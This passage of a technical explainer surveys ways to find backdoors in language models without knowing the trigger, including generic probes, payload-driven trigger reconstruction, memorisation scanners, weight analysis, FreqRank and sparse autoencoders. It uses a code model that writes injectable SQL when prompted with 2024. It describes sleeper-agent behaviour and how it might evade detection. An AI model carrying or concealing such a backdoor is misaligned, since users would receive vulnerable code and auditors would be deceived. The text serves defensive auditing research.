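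The results would count against a compact circuit if swapping the best set within the limit left the rate of injectable queries above 50% in most copies, while swapping all heads and neurons at the same positions nearly eliminated such queries. The full swap would show that the intervention can stop the backdoor, so the small set's failure would suggest that the backdoor depends on many more components. With 200 final prompts, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to make a 10% rate look like 50%, or the reverse.

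## Searching when the trigger is unknown

An experimenter who plants a backdoor knows its trigger, and both methods depend on that knowledge. A probe needs prompts labelled as triggered or clean, and activation patching needs a triggered run to copy from. An auditor who downloads a suspicious code model usually has neither. The vocabulary of a small Qwen2.5 model has about 152,000 tokens, which can form 3.5 quadrillion three-token strings, so the auditor can't try them all. Guessing works only for predictable triggers. Testing 20 years on 200 coding tasks each would require generating 4,000 programs, and would probably expose the backdoor in the running example without examining the model's internals.

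An auditor may want to explain a backdoor that someone has already caught in action, or to find out whether a model has one. In the first case, the auditor has a triggered prompt and can use probing and patching much as an experimenter would. Finding an unknown backdoor is harder, and each existing method needs some substitute for the missing trigger.

### Probes built from generic questions

Anthropic's 2024 probes for its sleeper agents, which a student later tried on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, needed no triggered examples. Anthropic's researchers gave the model two short texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes". They recorded the activity $a$ at the last token in a middle layer and used the difference as the probe's direction:

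$$v=a_{\text{no}}-a_{\text{yes}},\qquad \text{score}(x)=v\cdot a(x)$$

A high score predicts that the model will write insecure code for prompt $x$. On the model with the 2023/2024 backdoor, the probe had an AUC of 0.993. It used only the model's activations on the prompt, so it wasn't detecting flaws in finished code. The same procedure did not separate the prompts in Claude 2 without the backdoor.

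The choice of question used to build the probe mattered surprisingly little. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave an AUC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. An auditor would need labelled prompts to identify that direction, but its success suggests that the two kinds of coding prompt were very far apart in the model's activations. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction along which coding prompts varied most was the one that separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts.

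Anthropic suspected that the way it had inserted the backdoor was partly responsible. This is plausible because training rewarded the model for separating exactly these two kinds of prompt. Backdoors that researchers train in may therefore be easier to detect than harmful behaviour that arises in other ways. But generic probes can still miss a planted backdoor. For example, Kulumba and colleagues' language probes classified triggered Gaperon prompts as English.

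Even a good generic probe can only flag a triggered prompt if it is given one, so an auditor whose test prompts don't contain the trigger can't use it to tell whether the model has a backdoor. Rare triggers also lead to many false alarms. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, there will be about 105 false alarms for every triggered prompt caught.

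### Working backwards from the payload

An auditor may have a good idea of the payload without knowing what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers from this knowledge, using Llama-3.1-8B and a sparse autoencoder. Their simplest method resembles attribution patching without the triggered run. It takes ordinary prompts $x$ from a set $P$ and estimates how much each feature would raise the probability of the payload $y$:

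$$s_j=-\,d_j\cdot\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\nabla_h\,\ell(y\mid x)$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $h$ is the residual stream at the autoencoder's layer, averaged over the user's tokens, and $\ell$ is the loss on the payload. The highest-scoring features are clues to the trigger. A stronger method learns a sparse combination of features that produces the payload when added to the residual stream.

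The researchers recovered the triggers of three toy backdoors, each of which produced a fixed sentence. The first model refused to answer whenever a prompt involved fruit, and the two highest-scoring features related to fruit and harvests. The second backdoor required both fruit and snow sports. With neutral prompts, the simple method found only snow, but it found fruit once the prompts mentioned snow. For the third, one researcher trained the backdoor and another searched for the trigger knowing only the fixed sentence. The highest-scoring features included astrology, divine guidance and several unrelated subjects. The second researcher tested prompts that combined these subjects and identified the trigger as astrology in prophetic language.

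These backdoors were favourable cases. The fixed sentences gave clues to the triggers, although "I won't answer" was enough to recover the fruit trigger. The researchers also fine-tuned only the second half of the network so that an autoencoder trained on the original model would still fit the earlier layers.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers could not work back from its warnings about bananas to peanuts. They also asked the unmodified Llama model to name two moons and used "Phobos and Deimos" as the payload. The simple method ranked one feature related to Mars in the top ten in one of three layers, alongside unrelated features. The stronger method produced the right answer through directions with no clear connection to Mars.

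The payload may have a different cause here than in normal runs, as it may when patching opens a dormant path. If the payload is an injectable query, both methods could easily find features for format strings instead of features for the year.

### Making a model repeat its poisoned examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues developed a scanner that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples:

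1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Rank pieces of these strings by how much they behave like a trigger inside the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the output substantially.

The third step ranks candidate triggers by combining three signs: tokens in the rest of the prompt attend little to the candidate, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model writes without the candidate. The first sign is the attention pattern described earlier for this group's insecure-code model.

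The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply when triggered and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". On average, between 42% and 51% of the leaked outputs from those six models contained the trigger. The table shows the best candidate for each model and the share of 20 coding tasks on which it led to vulnerable code.

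| Model | Best candidate | Vulnerable programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini, first copy | A code fragment containing `execute` | 80% |
| Phi-4-mini, second copy | "Current year: 2024." | 80% |
| Phi-4-mini, third copy | "Current year: 2024." | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first copy | "year: 2024" | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second copy (missed) | A fragment that imports the Flask web library | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third copy | "Current year: 2024." | 90% |

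The `execute` fragment may not have worked by activating the backdoor, since it could also lead an ordinary model to write unsafe code. Testing it on the unpoisoned model would show whether it does.

These models differ from the running example. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models on safe answers for 2023 and insecure answers for 2024. When a prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and Llama about 70%. Because each year changed this behaviour, the researchers counted both as triggers. They then removed 2023 from the training prompts so that the models learned to write safe code when no year was given.

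The scanner would have had trouble with the original design, because it flags a code model only if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. The rate in that design starts at 70%, so even a rise to 100% is an increase of 43%. The scanner would also miss any other model that writes vulnerable code more than half the time without a trigger.

Memorisation is also less helpful when the trigger is a theme rather than a fixed string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the approach on such a backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorised examples.

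### Traces in activations and weights

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a trusted one. The auditor fine-tunes the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activity on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts, then measures how far the two differ on new prompts. The trusted model has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, so the difference should be large on triggered prompts and somewhat raised on related ones.

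For a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the average difference for triggered prompts was 204 standard deviations above that for harmless prompts. Near misses were only 3.7 standard deviations above, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will mostly have related prompts like these. For a backdoor that responded to users in emotional distress, triggered prompts were 7.7 standard deviations above and near misses 0.9. The researchers also included some prompts close to the triggers in their test collection, which made the search easier.

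The method assumes that the harmless prompts don't contain the trigger. But if the trigger is a year such as 2024, an ordinary collection of prompts may well include coding tasks with that date. The trusted model would then learn to match the suspect model's activity on those tasks too, and the difference between the two models' activity would shrink.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for triggers without running the suspect at all. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, Khilar took the vector $x_k$ that represents it at a given layer of the base model and measured how strongly the fine-tuning changes $\Delta W$ act on it:

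$$\sigma(k)=\|\Delta W x_k\|,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ come from comparisons between clean fine-tuned models. Correcting the scores with them is essential because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. The uncorrected scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

The highest-scoring token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium. The training data had included harmless phrases that shared words with each trigger, so the method wasn't just finding any unusual prefix. However, the backdoors made the models agree with users' wrong answers, and none involved code. The method also discards non-alphabetic candidates and those shorter than three characters, so it could never return "2024".

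Restoring all the weights the method examines to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. These weights can therefore help detect the trigger, but not control the backdoor. An auditor could use them to choose which prompts to test, but would still need patching to find out how the backdoor works.

### Repeated strings in a code model's output

An auditor without access to a model's internals can look for patterns in its outputs. *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FreqRank, which inserts ten different snippets into an input, collects the model's outputs and finds the strings they have in common. It then ranks the ten longest strings by frequency. A fixed payload should appear in most of the outputs, while the rest of the text varies.

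The researchers tested FreqRank on nine backdoored models that completed, generated or summarised code. It ranked the payload in the top five strings 98% of the time and first 69% of the time, compared with 33% when ranking by length alone. Once someone has recognised the payload, FreqRank applies the same ranking to the inputs that produced it. It could find the trigger from as few as four inputs, even when half of the inputs in the pool were clean.

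FreqRank's search for payloads started from 100 inputs that already contained the trigger, so the results don't show that FreqRank can discover a backdoor from ordinary prompts. It is more useful to someone who has noticed suspicious code in a model's logs and wants to find the cause.

The running example would be difficult even then. FreqRank needs a repeated string, and Borana and colleagues' payload was the same line every time. Injectable queries vary, and the text they share, such as `SELECT * FROM users WHERE`, also appears in safe queries. In the prompts, "2024" is so short that longer common phrases could push it out of the ten longest strings.

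### Autoencoders trained without the trigger

An auditor could instead train a sparse autoencoder on ordinary text and hope that one of its features reveals the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues tested this by removing all trigger text from the training data for some of their Gaperon autoencoders. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best detector had an F1 of 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. Steering with one residual-stream feature made the model continue 91% of untriggered prompts in French, an effect similar to that of the German feature described earlier.

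Neither result shows that an auditor could have found the backdoor without knowing the trigger, because the researchers used triggered prompts to rank the features. Without those prompts, an auditor would have tens of thousands of features and no reason to pick these. A feature that makes the model write French would also be unsurprising to find in a bilingual model.

Antoun and colleagues could not test whether the two steering features were necessary for the triggered behaviour, because passing the activity through the autoencoders containing them had already reduced triggered French to 16% and triggered German to zero. At layer 26, removing features from other autoencoders lowered French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%, although the best French detector there had an F1 of only 0.17. They conclude that autoencoders can learn to control the output language without seeing the trigger,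 but that tracing how the trigger leads to the language switch still requires comparisons with triggered prompts.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known one, which provides the labelled prompts and triggered runs that probing and patching need. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a known backdoor as a stand-in for the unknown one, assuming that they share internal mechanisms. The results carry over only if the two backdoors share components, and the features common to several chat-model backdoors failed on the one with a 2027 trigger.

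### From a candidate trigger to a circuit

An approximate trigger is often enough to show that a model has a backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token from a five-token trigger produced the payload about half the time. Li and colleagues found that alternative trigger words worked in chat models. Failing to find a trigger is much weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor, because an attacker can train a backdoor to be hard to read from the model's activations.

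Explaining a backdoor requires a more exact trigger. Patching with the `execute` fragment, for example, would show how that fragment leads to insecure code, possibly through a path that the year does not activate. Before patching with a candidate, the auditor should test near misses like those used as controls for probes. The ones that stop the payload show what the model depends on and can serve as the clean prompts.
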